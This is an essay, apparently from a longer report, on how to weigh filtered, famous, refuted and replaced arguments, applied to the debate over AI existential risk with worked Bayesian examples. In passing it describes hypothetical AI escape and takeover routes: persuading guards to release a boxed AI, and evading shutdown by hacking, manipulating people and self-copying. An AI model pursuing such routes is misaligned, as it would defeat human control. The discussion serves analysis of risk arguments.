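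In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument just because somebody selected it. People who already know the case well have usually heard their own side's best arguments, so they have no reason to imagine that the speaker is hiding others. For them, the unwelcome argument still counts as evidence. Suspecting hidden counterarguments is fair when someone hears one side of an unfamiliar question for the first time.

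Yudkowsky says that, in a way, nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. A commenter objected that creationists' bad arguments can't confirm the theory, which should be judged by its predictions. The commenter is right that the predictions are far better evidence. But creationists have had a strong motive to find a good objection, so their failure to present one counts a little in favour of evolution, especially for a listener who can't check the predictions.

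### How arguments become famous

The economist Robin Hanson commented that we really want to know which filters are typical of doctors, lawyers, parents and so on. For arguments about AI, one filter is that the people who spread them often choose what an audience can follow. Max Harms, whose defence of a popular book on the subject is discussed below, says that the book gives simple arguments and then spends many words on intuition because uninformed readers can best engage with that. An argument that becomes well known this way may be sound, but its fame is poor evidence that it is the strongest.

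Harms also recalls that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, used to spend a lot of time debating whether a superintelligent AI could talk its human guards into letting it out of a sealed computer. The scenario was vivid and easy to argue about. Almost nobody discusses it now, because companies have connected AI systems to the internet without being persuaded by an AI, which made the assumption that people would keep a dangerous AI locked up look too optimistic. Someone who noticed only that people had stopped discussing the argument could mistakenly think it had been refuted.

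It also helps to ask specialists who worry about AI why they do. If most of them name the famous argument, q is probably high and the argument's failure matters. If they give other reasons and mention the famous one only when introducing the subject to beginners, q is low. They may misremember what convinced them, but their answers are better evidence than the argument's popularity.

### A limit to reasoning about the speaker

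The AI safety researcher Abram Demski finds a difficulty in Yudkowsky's solution. To update on the fact that a speaker said something, a listener has to reason about how the speaker decides what to say. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that this can be impossible to compute even when the speaker's next remark is easy to predict. According to his argument, no listener who updates by Bayes' rule can meet all of these conditions:

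- The listener gives some probability to every list of statements that a computer program could produce.
- The listener trusts the speaker, and so is certain of X on the assumption that the speaker claims X.
- The listener never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 100%.
- A computer program could work out the listener's probabilities.

Suppose the speaker recites theorems of arithmetic, one after another. After enough of them, the listener may become more than 50% confident that the speaker is working through every theorem that follows from the standard axioms. If the speaker is doing this, every theorem will eventually come up. Since the speaker is honest, the listener must already give each theorem a probability above 50%, even those nobody has proved yet, and its negation a probability below 50%. A program that could compute the listener's probabilities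 could therefore separate all the theorems from all the statements that the axioms refute, and no program can do that.

Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches the proof. He also grants that the usual method remains compelling in practice and that he has no practical example of it failing. The method works well for coins and game shows, where the listener can write down exactly how the speaker chooses. His second point, which is more relevant to an argument's fame, is that even with a good model of how hidden causes produce what we hear, it is much easier to predict what we will hear from the causes than to infer the causes from what we heard.

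Nobody can fully model how an argument about AI became famous, because publishers, journalists, forum votes and luck can all play a part. A reader can still try several values of q and see whether the answer changes enough to matter. In the model above, varying q from 0% to 100% moves the final credence between 30% and 17.6%.

### When weak support lowers belief

Experiments have found that people lower their belief in a claim after hearing weak evidence for it. In *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011) asked people to judge how likely certain public policies were to achieve their aims. Those who read one weak reason to expect success gave lower estimates than those who read no reason, even though people who judged the reason separately thought it supported success. In another of their experiments, weak positive evidence made people less willing to bet on the outcome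 of the 2010 US congressional elections.

One explanation is that the listeners assumed the speaker had nothing better. *James Is Polite and Punctual (and Useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) gives a Bayesian account of this inference in the case of faint praise. A reference that mentions only a student's good manners and punctuality can do harm, because a referee who knew of anything more impressive would have mentioned it.

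Suppose, with invented figures, that an admissions tutor thinks it 50% likely that James is good at mathematics. His mathematics teacher would write only "polite and punctual" for 5% of good students and 40% of weak ones. That reference has a Bayes factor of 1/8, so the tutor's credence falls to 11%. If the same words came from a neighbour who had never seen James do mathematics, the factor would be about 1. The teacher's words count against James only because the teacher could have praised his mathematics and didn't.

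Fernbach and colleagues tested this explanation for their own results and rejected it. They concluded that people had focused on the one weak cause in front of them and forgotten other possible causes of the same outcome. For example, a small grant to a town's bus service makes bus use slightly more likely to rise, so it is a mistake to become less confident of a rise after reading about the grant. Someone who does has probably stopped thinking about fuel prices and new housing.

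Someone who hears one far-fetched story about AI taking over the world may start to think catastrophe less likely, which can be sensible or mistaken. If a well-informed speaker offered the story as the best available, the listener may be right. But if the listener has merely stopped thinking about other ways catastrophe could happen, they have made the mistake that Fernbach and colleagues describe. One check is to ask whether the listener's belief would drop as much if the story had come up by chance. If it would, the drop can't come from a valid inference about the speaker.

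### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

A dispute of this kind arose over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its thesis is that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) with anything like present methods, everyone will die. This is much stronger than the claim that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing catastrophe.

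The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and found its authors overconfident. He complained that they relied on metaphors and parables, especially a comparison of AI training to biological evolution, without addressing how the two differ. He put the chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone or take control from humanity at 2.6%, which he considered alarmingly high.

Harms, who researches alignment at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He called the book a "101-level" introduction, kept short for the general public, and said a non-expert who finished it as pessimistic as its authors would be making an error. He attributed their pessimism to years of failing to find solutions, which a short book can't convey. He thought it "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it isn't conclusive, since "that's a problem with your body of evidence,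 not the ideas themselves".

A commenter on LessWrong objected that a lack of evidence for an idea does sound like a problem with the idea. Harms answered with an example. Suppose that, before the telescope was invented, somebody claims that the planets are other worlds, many with moons, and supports this with a convoluted and perhaps invalid philosophical argument. The listener is right not to be convinced, but "lack of proof" doesn't belong on a list of reasons against the claim. If the listener thought the claim 1% likely before hearing the argument and still does, the accurate explanation for the doubt is that the claim seemed unlikely to begin with. The commenter replied that a person who believed in the moons on such grounds would have been right only by luck. Harms thought this missed the point, and replaced the planets with an unspecified "wild idea X".

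The commenter then argued that someone who writes a whole book on a position would collect the best arguments for it. If the commenter read the leading expert's book and found no convincing evidence, they would count that against the position, because it is more conclusive than not having done much research.

Harms accepted that missing evidence counts against a claim when the claim predicts that we would have it. If the thesis had been that doom is obvious, the lack of agreement among experts would be a strong reason to reject it. He also asked what updating on the book's failure to convince would look like in Bayesian terms.

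We can answer him with a slightly modified model of fame. Let a be the chance that a convincing case exists if the thesis is true, b the chance that one seems to exist if the thesis is false, and q the chance that the book would contain the case if there were one. The Bayes factor of an unconvincing book is (1 − aq)/(1 − bq). The commenter and Harms disagree about both a and q. The table below uses invented figures, with b at 20% and a reader who starts with 30% credence in the thesis.

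| | Full statement by experts (q = 80%) | Short introduction (q = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis strongly predicts a convincing case (a = 60%) | 21.0% | 27.2% |
| Thesis barely predicts one (a = 25%) | 29.0% | 29.7% |

The commenter is right only if the top left cell of the table applies. An unconvincing book is substantial evidence against its thesis only if, were the thesis true, a convincing case would probably exist and the book would probably include it. Harms can argue against either assumption. His organisation expects agreement about very powerful AI to be hard to reach before such AI arrives, so there may be no convincing case yet even if the thesis is true. The book is also an introduction, so it may leave out the most convincing case that does exist.

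Even so, Harms goes too far in saying that an unconvincing case is, by default, no reason to disbelieve. Every cell in the table is below 30%. If a convincing book could have raised a reader's credence, conservation of expected evidence requires an unconvincing one to lower it. This is hard to see in his 1% example because the numbers are so small. Even a Bayes factor of 0.5 would only lower 1% to about 0.5%, which is easy to describe as no change.

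Defending the book as an introduction also means relying on a longer case, and one of the book's defenders in the discussion said that Yudkowsky has written millions of words on the subject. A reader who studies that longer case and still isn't convinced can't blame the book's length, and should use a higher q. A reader who has seen only the book should make a small reduction and treat the question as open.

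Another reviewer in the discussion instead said that the book did not really argue for its title at all. This reviewer agreed that a short book couldn't justify near-certainty, but thought it should have included a disclaimer saying so and a summary of what had made the authors so sure. On this view, the book's failure to convince reflects a flaw in the book and is only weak evidence about AI, which is close to what Harms believes.

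The same reviewer had wondered for years why Yudkowsky is so much more pessimistic than other researchers, such as Paul Christiano. The reviewer gives Christiano's estimate as a 20% chance of extinction within ten years of powerful AI and takes Yudkowsky's figure to be around 99%, although Harms says Yudkowsky objects to giving specific probabilities. The reviewer's best explanation was that Yudkowsky had found a flaw in every alignment proposal he had seen, but many less pessimistic researchers don't know of a proposal that works either.

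That would also be an inference from failed arguments, but one that makes catastrophe seem more likely. Its strength depends on how likely researchers were to have found a working proposal by now, if one is possible. Suppose someone starts out 70% confident that researchers can solve alignment in time. If they had a 30% chance of finding a sound proposal by now, assuming the problem is solvable, the absence of one lowers that confidence to 62%. If the chance was 90%, the confidence falls to 19%. For the failed proposals alone to lower it to 1%, the person would need to be about 99.6% sure that a solution, if there were one, would already be known.

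## Allow for uneven effort in finding arguments and objections

The absence of a good argument is informative only if somebody has looked for one, and people seldom look equally hard on both sides of a question. Suppose each side has ten independent arguments available, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5 in its favour. Someone who started at even odds and heard all twenty would stay at 50%. But if more people work on one side, a reader might hear eight of its arguments and only two of the other side's. That reader would multiply the factors and reach 92%, even if everything they heard was true and their arithmetic was correct.

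Robin Hanson's *Argument Selection Bias* discusses this problem and several remedies. One remedy is to consider only very simple arguments, because there may be few enough to go through them all. But simple arguments can favour one side. Hanson's example of a contrarian claim is the conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks. Most people know a few short arguments for dismissing it, while anyone who studies the details mostly finds arguments that believers have worked out, so the simple arguments are biased against the claim and the complex ones are biased towards it. Catastrophe from AI has long been a contrarian idea too, so the simple arguments about it may be too reassuring and the complex ones too alarming.

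Hanson thinks the cause of the uneven effort matters most. His example is academic arguments about policy, most of which come from left-wing academics. If academics started out evenly divided and moved left because of the arguments they found, there is little bias to worry about. If most were already left-wing when they started, their later arguments are a biased sample, although the arguments that first drew them into academia may not be.

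Listeners can also discount an argument because the person making it is good at arguing. This works among acquaintances, but when an argument has passed through many people, listeners can only judge the communities on each side. Those who can't make themselves discount enough might avoid a suspect source altogether, but one of Hanson's readers pointed out that this risks a new selection bias in their choice of sources.

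### Who stays to hear the rest

The people who judge the arguments may also be unrepresentative. The economist Philip Trammell described how this can happen without any dishonesty. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who find them weak move on. The others look further and hear a second round, and more of them leave. After a few rounds, most of those who know the arguments in depth believe the claim.

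Suppose 1,000 people start listening to three arguments for a claim, and each argument convinces 40% of the people who hear it, whatever they thought of the others. Anyone who finds an argument unconvincing leaves, so 400 people remain after the first argument and 160 after the second. If people believe the claim when at least two of the three arguments convince them, all 160 who hear all three believe it. If all 1,000 had stayed to the end, 35% would have believed it.

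The agreement of the 160 is no evidence for the claim, because everyone who stayed to the end would also have agreed if each argument had convinced only 10% of its listeners, though only 10 people would have stayed. The proportion who stay is therefore a better guide to the quality of the arguments than the opinions of those who stayed.

Refuting the first argument does not undo the selection. Of the 160, 40% find both remaining arguments convincing, but only 16% of the original 1,000 would have, because everyone who was unconvinced by the second argument left before hearing the third. A reader who responds to a refutation by asking what the specialists still believe will get an answer too favourable to the claim.

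One reply to Trammell is that the people who stay may have heard the most persuasive arguments first by luck, but they later hear the weak ones and the objections too. If the claim is false, they may eventually reject it, and for better reasons than the people who left early. In the example, suppose the 160 hear an objection that changes the minds of 75% of them if the claim is false and 25% if it is true. Then 40 people still believe the claim if it is false and 120 if it is true, so a well-informed person's opinion is evidence again, with a Bayes factor of 3. But this requires that the people who changed their minds still count as well informed. If they move to another field and nobody asks them, the remaining specialists all believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

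Another commenter complained that prominent advocates concentrate on one line of argument, such as a very fast rise in AI ability, and don't make it clear enough that AI could go wrong in other ways. A newcomer may hear only that argument, reject it and leave. If critics later refute it, the newcomer was right about that argument but knows no more about the others.

Surveys show roughly the pattern that Trammell's model predicts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, only about 10% of those invited. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and 63% of the whole group had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field concludes that advocates should explain the basic concepts better, which makes sense if unfamiliarity keeps people from worrying. But people who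 aren't worried also have less reason to read about AI safety, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

A better test is to keep sceptics engaged with the arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' odds therefore rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, though many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project.

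Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the case doesn't explain the sceptics' doubts. But the organisers had chosen the sceptics for their scepticism, and they may have been harder to persuade than the average person who loses interest. They also gave little weight to theoretical arguments and expected to respond more to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, so their 2023 forecasts don't show what they would think after seeing later systems.

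People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are unrepresentative in the other direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, where the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Attendees who already knew the subject moved less, as they should if they had already taken the arguments into account. But the audience started at 50%, while the median probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment was 11% in the informal polls of Americans described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The questions differ, but the audience was probably more worried than most people to begin with.

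### Sempere's doubts about the case for AI risk

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, applied this kind of reasoning to AI risk. He objected to estimates such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and put his own at about 10%. In his view, a small and intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has spent as much time looking for arguments that it isn't.

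Sempere quotes a colleague who compared this uneven effort to Christian apologetics. More people work full time on defending Christianity than on attacking it, so the defenders have answers to all the common objections, and many critics have never heard those answers. Similarly, someone who thinks the case for AI risk is nonsense is unlikely to spend years writing against it. If they did, their arguments might be much more competitive. The discussion also included an opposing example, in which defenders of evolution had well-prepared answers to creationists and were right.

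Sempere describes how advocates can win every debate and still be overconfident. Each newcomer raises a different doubt, and advocates answer these doubts one at a time, but nobody has weighed all the objections together against the whole case.

An employee of MIRI replied that people may have put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that this effort was shallower, such as trying to win an argument at the office or writing a newspaper column. The employee also thought that uneven effort matters less as a debate gets older. If one side works ten times as hard, that matters a lot when people are looking for the tenth argument but much less when they are looking for the thousandth. By then, readers can examine the arguments on both sides themselves.

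MIRI's history is relevant to Hanson's question about what caused the uneven effort. According to the employee, MIRI's founders set out to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and became worried when they examined their assumption that it would turn out well. If so, the arguments that changed their minds are less suspect than those that they and their recruits found later. Refuting one of the early arguments would then weaken the case for AI risk more than refuting a later one, because uneven effort affected the early arguments less.

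Another respondent, an employee of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, agreed with much of what Sempere wrote but had already allowed for it. This person found the arguments for AI risk persuasive but had lowered the resulting probability to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's. Applying the discount again would count the same worries twice. The employee added that if many people discount in this way, worried specialists have an incentive to give more extreme figures.

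The MIRI employee is right that readers can judge an argument without knowing how hard anyone worked to find it. The discount for uneven effort should apply to what readers can't check, such as whether there is a better objection that nobody has written down. It should also apply to agreement among specialists, for the reason Trammell gives.

### How refutations spread

People also choose which refutations to pass on, and they may choose one because it is short, reassuring, or useful to a company or campaign. It may still be right, but many people who hear it will never hear the reply. For example, "There are no coherence theorems" is much easier to repeat than the discussion in which Shah and Thornley worked out what that meant.

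In the first of AI Impacts' polls, each participant read one argument for AI risk with counterarguments listed under it. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their probability of catastrophe, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their probability and 15% lowered it. The polls were casual and the first was very small, but the organisers think the counterarguments explain the difference. If so, people's conclusions depended on whether they saw a brief objection with no answer to it. Participants also weren't good at recognising a relevant argument. One argument said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling of eleven.

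The number of critics also matters. Suppose a critic finds the flaw in a flawed argument half the time, and wrongly reports a flaw in a sound one 10% of the time. If a reader picks one critic in advance and that critic reports a flaw, the odds that the argument is flawed rise fivefold. Now suppose ten critics examine the argument independently and publish only if they think they have found a flaw. At least one will publish 99.9% of the time if the argument is flawed, but also 65% of the time if it is sound. Learning only that someone has published a refutation should then raise the odds of a flaw by about half.

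Famous arguments attract many critics, so the existence of a refutation is weaker evidence against them than against obscure ones. Readers who can follow the refutation don't need to adjust for the number of critics. For example, anyone who works through Heawood's map can see that Kempe's method for four-coloring maps fails on it, however many other people were looking for a mistake.

### When arguments against AI risk fail

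The same reasoning applies when critics of AI risk turn out to be wrong. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The failure of counter-arguments argument* that this should make people more worried. If you can't find a flaw in an argument, you may have missed it. If many knowledgeable critics have tried and failed, their failure is much better evidence that the argument is sound. Armstrong attributed 30% of the strength of the case for AI risk to the argument itself and 70% to the failure of counterarguments. Successful criticism would have lowered his belief, so by conservation of expected evidence its failure had to raise it. He added that if defenders keep patching an argument to meet criticism, that is strong evidence against it.

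As with the search for a working alignment proposal, critics' failure to find a flaw in an argument is stronger evidence that it is sound when they have searched more thoroughly. When critics find nothing wrong with an argument that had a 50% chance of being flawed, that chance falls to 9% if they would have found 90% of flaws, but only to 44% if they would have found 20%.

The search for objections seems not to have been very thorough when Armstrong wrote. He said himself that the most prominent people in AI hadn't yet seriously tried to refute the case for AI risk. One of his readers pointed out that parts of the case were hard to find in a convenient form, so the lack of good criticism might only mean that few critics had been able to study it. Sempere's colleague adds that the strongest sceptics tend to leave for other work. Prominent researchers have since taken up the question and disagreed.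 Field contrasts Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero.

Armstrong's readers also objected that people who strongly believe a claim tend to find every objection to it weak, so they can't rely on their own impression that the critics have failed. Armstrong agreed. He also accepted that an argument's failure to convince experts counts against it, though he thought this a small worry. Another reader thought that if a hundred experts all made the same mistaken objection, the later ones would add little evidence. Armstrong thought the repetition showed that the experts couldn't find a better objection. The reader answered that each expert might have stopped at the first objection that seemed good enough. Armstrong's inference is sound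 only if the experts were trying to find the best objection.

A contributor to another forum discussion described a hypothetical case that meets this condition. Ten of the world's top AI experts spend two weeks trying to understand the arguments of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They then reject the arguments, mainly because they have philosophical doubts about whether machines can have minds, even though their hosts have tried hard to draw out other objections. The contributor thought that both organisations should then become more confident.

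This is correct only if good objections would have made them less confident. Suppose the experts have a 60% chance of offering only feeble objections if AI is that dangerous, and a 30% chance if it isn't. For someone who starts at 30%, feeble objections raise the probability to 46% and good ones lower it to 20%. Another contributor doubted that good objections would make the organisations less confident, and expected the organisations to say that being taken seriously by such people showed they were on the right track. Every outcome would then confirm their belief, as in the witch trials that Spee described.

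### Three popular sceptical arguments

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments from interviews and opinion pieces and finds that all three fall short. It uses "existential risk" to mean human extinction, which is narrower than the conclusion this report discusses.

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today, for instance by increasing investment in AI and getting politicians to focus on future systems. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

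The Argument from Human Frailty assumes that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness. It concludes that because we already have reason to deal with those failings, we need not devote many resources to scenarios of AI takeover. The paper's main objection is that dealing with the failings may require studying those scenarios to find out which failings matter most. The argument's premise would also be trivial if its defenders traced every technological disaster to some human failing.

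Refuting these two arguments should hardly change anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction, because they are mostly about where to spend attention and money. Similarly, a fire drill takes time away from lessons whether or not the school is likely to burn. Refuting the Distraction Argument is no reason to raise the estimate if accepting it would have been no reason to lower it.

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument does bear on the probability. AI could destroy humanity only if people built a superintelligence, let it control essential resources or weapons, and failed to switch it off, so they would have several chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get around the later checkpoints by hacking, manipulating people and copying itself. The first checkpoint, the decision whether to build one, is more promising, but people would have to recognise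 the danger in time and agree not to go ahead. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

This reply only partly weakens the argument. It assumes that a superintelligence could do these things faster than people could respond, which many sceptics doubt. One disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues identified was whether killing all humans would be difficult even for an advanced AI. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute. This doesn't make the reply wrong, but readers who would consider a company's interests when it defends its products should also consider an advocate's interests.

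A reader who had relied on the checkpoints should consider catastrophe somewhat more likely. The failure of all three arguments is much weaker evidence about sceptical arguments in general, because these three come from the popular media. Swoboda and colleagues note that hardly any scholarly publications develop the case against existential risk systematically. The best sceptical argument may therefore not have been written yet.

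### What symmetry requires

Applying the same rules to both sides can still lead to updates of different sizes. The failure of a carefully developed argument after years of work should change beliefs more than the failure of a remark from an interview, whichever side it supports. But someone who excuses the failure of a famous argument for AI risk because it was only a simplified version must also excuse the failure of "we can always turn it off", and look for a sceptic who has thought about why turning it off might be difficult. Likewise, a sceptic who halves the odds of catastrophe when a popular argument for it fails should be ready to double them when an equally good and well-tested argument against it fails.

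One way to check is to describe the refutation without mentioning which side it hurts. For example, the description might say that a well-known argument, defended for ten years, turns out to rely on a premise that few specialists now accept. The reader can then decide how strongly this counts against the argument's conclusion before considering whether the conclusion was that AI is dangerous or safe.

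## Decide what it means when a new argument replaces the old one

When a famous argument fails, its defenders often have another one ready for the same conclusion, which can look suspicious. Suppose a man refuses to travel by train because it is too expensive. When fares come down, he says the train is too slow, and when a faster service starts, he says it is too crowded. His friends will suspect that he made up his mind first and that none of these reasons matters to him.

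A doctor can reasonably do much the same thing. Suppose a patient has lost a lot of weight without trying, and the doctor suspects a serious illness. The first test comes back negative, so the doctor thinks of a different illness and orders another test. The doctor is still worried because the negative test hasn't explained the weight loss. Still, each negative test should make the doctor a little less worried, because a serious illness might well have shown up on it.

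### The suspicion at its strongest

In a 2020 forum debate, a sceptic applied this suspicion to the arguments in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the early case for AI risk. The sceptic asked why researchers would need different arguments if the old ones were sound. He or she expected people to refine a sound argument, but many of the new ones seemed to have different starting points. The sceptic did not think it mattered that the new arguments came from new people, because newcomers who found the old ones convincing would have kept using them.

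This is a reasonable inference for a reader who can't judge the old arguments directly, since it suggests that people who know them well have stopped trusting them. A reader who has already accepted a refutation learns much less from the change. They already know the old argument fails, so they shouldn't lower their credence again just because specialists have noticed too. The remaining worry is that the specialists would have kept their conclusion whatever happened to their arguments.

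Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company, and critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They find "no standard argument to respond to", so they settle on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares as the nearest thing to one. They have a commercial interest in the answer, but the problem they describe is real. If advocates treat every refutation as a problem for only one version of the case, no refutation will ever lower their belief. But there would also be no standard argument if AI posed several separate dangers.

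### Repairs, additions and replacements

The sceptic's opponent in the 2020 debate replied that work on a problem Bostrom didn't discuss is no evidence that his arguments were unsound. The opponent's example was inner alignment, the problem that a system trained on one objective may end up pursuing another. The sceptic agreed and called this work a refinement, because Bostrom had already warned that an AI's objective might not match ours and the newer work found a second place where the mismatch could arise. The sceptic's better example was an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which includes a future that ends "with a whimper". That seemed quite unlike Bostrom's picture of one project gaining control of the world.

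To tell these cases apart, a reader can find the step that critics refuted and ask whether the new argument still needs it. If the new argument uses the same reasoning with that step fixed, it is a repair. If someone could accept the new argument while rejecting everything distinctive about the old one, it is separate. In that case, it matters whether the old argument still holds. The table uses the earlier example of a reader whose credence was 30% with the old argument and 12% without it, with a hypothetical Bayes factor of 2 for a separate new argument.

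| What has happened | What the reader should do | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| The old argument fails and nothing takes its place | Remove its support | 12% |
| Someone repairs the old argument completely | Restore its support | 30% |
| The old argument fails and a separate one appears | Remove the old support, then double the odds | 21% |
| The old argument stands and a separate one appears | Double the odds | 46% |

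The easiest mistake to make is in the third row, where readers may stay at 30% because there is still an argument for the conclusion. Staying at 30% is right only if the new argument is as strong as the old one.

A new argument may also deserve less weight than the old one had before it was refuted, because fewer people have looked for flaws in it. A participant in another forum discussion thought that almost all arguments about the future are bad, since they have to invent new concepts, and that none deserves even a moderate probability until people have worked hard to find how it might be wrong.

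A change in what researchers work on is also easy to mistake for a change in what they believe. They may drop a problem because they can't make progress on it, or because funders prefer quicker results. One contributor to the 2020 discussions added that a mistaken idea can be a necessary step, since people may have had to work with utility functions for a while before they could see what was wrong with assuming them.

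### Ngo's three explanations

At a conference on advanced AI, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo was struck by how much people's reasons for worrying differed. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he sorted them into six arguments, any of which a person could believe without the others. The original one was that a superintelligent AI would maximise some utility function, improve too quickly for anyone to correct it, and seize control. Others concerned economic competition, misuse, and whether any human could safely hold absolute power.

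Ngo thought that so many arguments for one conclusion were weak evidence against their quality. If a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change, he wrote, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition", meaning reasoning biased towards what people want to believe. But he also gave a comparison, which he credits to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have feared that governments would use them deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that they would destabilise politics, or that they would start a chain reaction far larger than intended. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have had equally mixed reasons, and it would have been right to worry. So a danger can be real even when people give varied reasons for fearing it. Like the four-colour theorem, though, this example was picked with hindsight, so it can't show how often such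 movements are right.

Wei Dai, who had taken part in the early debates about AI safety, objected in the discussion of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* that many of the supposedly newer arguments were there from the beginning, but that people hadn't written them up as clearly or emphasised them as much. For example, early advocates had hoped for a single dominant AI partly because they feared that competition among many would end badly. He therefore thought it unfair to suggest that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had kept their conclusion and changed their reasons.

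Ngo apologised and explained that he had meant the field as a whole. As a newcomer who might be wrong, he listed the changes he thought had happened in the previous decade. Researchers worried more about how to make an AI pursue the intended goal at all, and less about an AI redesigning itself to become more intelligent. More of them expected gradual progress, and critics had attacked the coherence argument. He suggested three explanations, any of which could be partly right:

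- New people joined the field because of the original arguments, then came to disagree with them and developed their own.
- Some of the original advocates changed their minds significantly.
- People misinterpreted the original advocates, or the advocates had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others, so that only the emphasis has changed.

He thought that new people with new arguments, or old advocates with changed minds, would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. A mere change of emphasis would not. (The importance of AI safety is a different claim from the conclusion of this report, because the work could be worth doing even if catastrophe were unlikely.)

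Vaniver, another commenter, thought the change was mostly one of emphasis and explained how it could have happened. If engineers could reach superintelligence only by building an AI that did most of the remaining work itself, then self-improvement was an essential part of the argument. Successes with narrower AI systems made it more plausible that engineers could build all the components directly. On this account, the part about self-improvement became unnecessary without being refuted.

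If a supposedly new argument appears in documents from before the old one came under attack, nobody invented it to rescue the conclusion. Outsiders can check these documents, whereas "we always thought so" is a convenient claim about private beliefs from ten years ago that they can't easily check. Wei Dai gave examples of such documents, including an early proposal by Yudkowsky for how an AI should decide what humans want, which Dai thought took the unreliability of human values into account.

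Ngo later added a note saying he now saw three of his arguments, and part of a fourth, as aspects of one core "second species" argument, which is that AI will make humans only the second most intelligent species. So any count of the arguments a field has abandoned or added depends on how someone has divided them up.

### How much change to expect

Ngo and Wei Dai then discussed how much such changes should count. Wei Dai pointed out that even an important field will have some newcomers who reject the founders' arguments and some founders who change their minds. He thought these changes count against the field only if there are more of them than you would expect in an important field, and he didn't think there were. Ngo didn't think the expected number was a special threshold. He had found more changes than he previously thought there were, so he had become slightly less confident that AI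 safety mattered, though his opinion of the original arguments might have dropped only from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

Wei Dai then realised that he had misunderstood Ngo as saying that anyone who considers these changes for the first time should become less confident. He agreed that someone should become less confident if they discover that more has changed than they had believed.

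An example with invented figures shows why both points are right. Suppose a field's arguments are 70% likely to shift within ten years if its conclusion is true, and 80% likely if it is false. A shift has a Bayes factor of 7/8, so a reader who gave the conclusion a 30% probability should lower it to 27.3%. The change is small because researchers who are right also revise their arguments. We can now divide the shifts into moderate and large ones, keeping the same totals.

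| How much the arguments changed | Probability if the conclusion is true | Probability if it is false | Credence afterwards (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 30% | 20% | 39% |
| Somewhat | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| A great deal | 20% | 30% | 22% |

A reader who has never thought about whether the arguments changed, and learns that they changed somewhat, should stay at 30%, as Wei Dai's first reply suggests. But a reader who believed the arguments had hardly changed should have been at 39%, and should drop to 30% on learning that they changed somewhat. Ngo made this kind of update.

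Wei Dai's original rule still needs a small correction. It compares the observed change with what we would expect in an important field, but the Bayes factor also depends on what we would expect in an unimportant one. If only 30% of fields with a false conclusion changed moderately, because most of the others fell into complete confusion, the same moderate change would be evidence for the conclusion.

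Critics have to be consistent too. If they would have called the field dogmatic and lowered their credence in AI risk had its arguments stayed the same since 2014, they can't also lower it because the arguments changed.

### A proof with a gap

In an interview, Ben Garfinkel, who has criticised the classic arguments, compared them to a mathematical proof in which one assumption looks wrong and some steps are missing (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). The proof fails as written, but the intuitions behind it may still make some sense. Perhaps the proof can do without the assumption, or someone can fill in the steps. Garfinkel said it would be wrong to infer from such holes that the conclusion is false.

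Kempe's proof had a gap of this sort, and the proof that finally worked used his colour swaps. But mathematicians could check every attempted repair, so for 86 years they knew that nobody had succeeded. With AI risk, people can disagree indefinitely about whether somebody has filled the gap.

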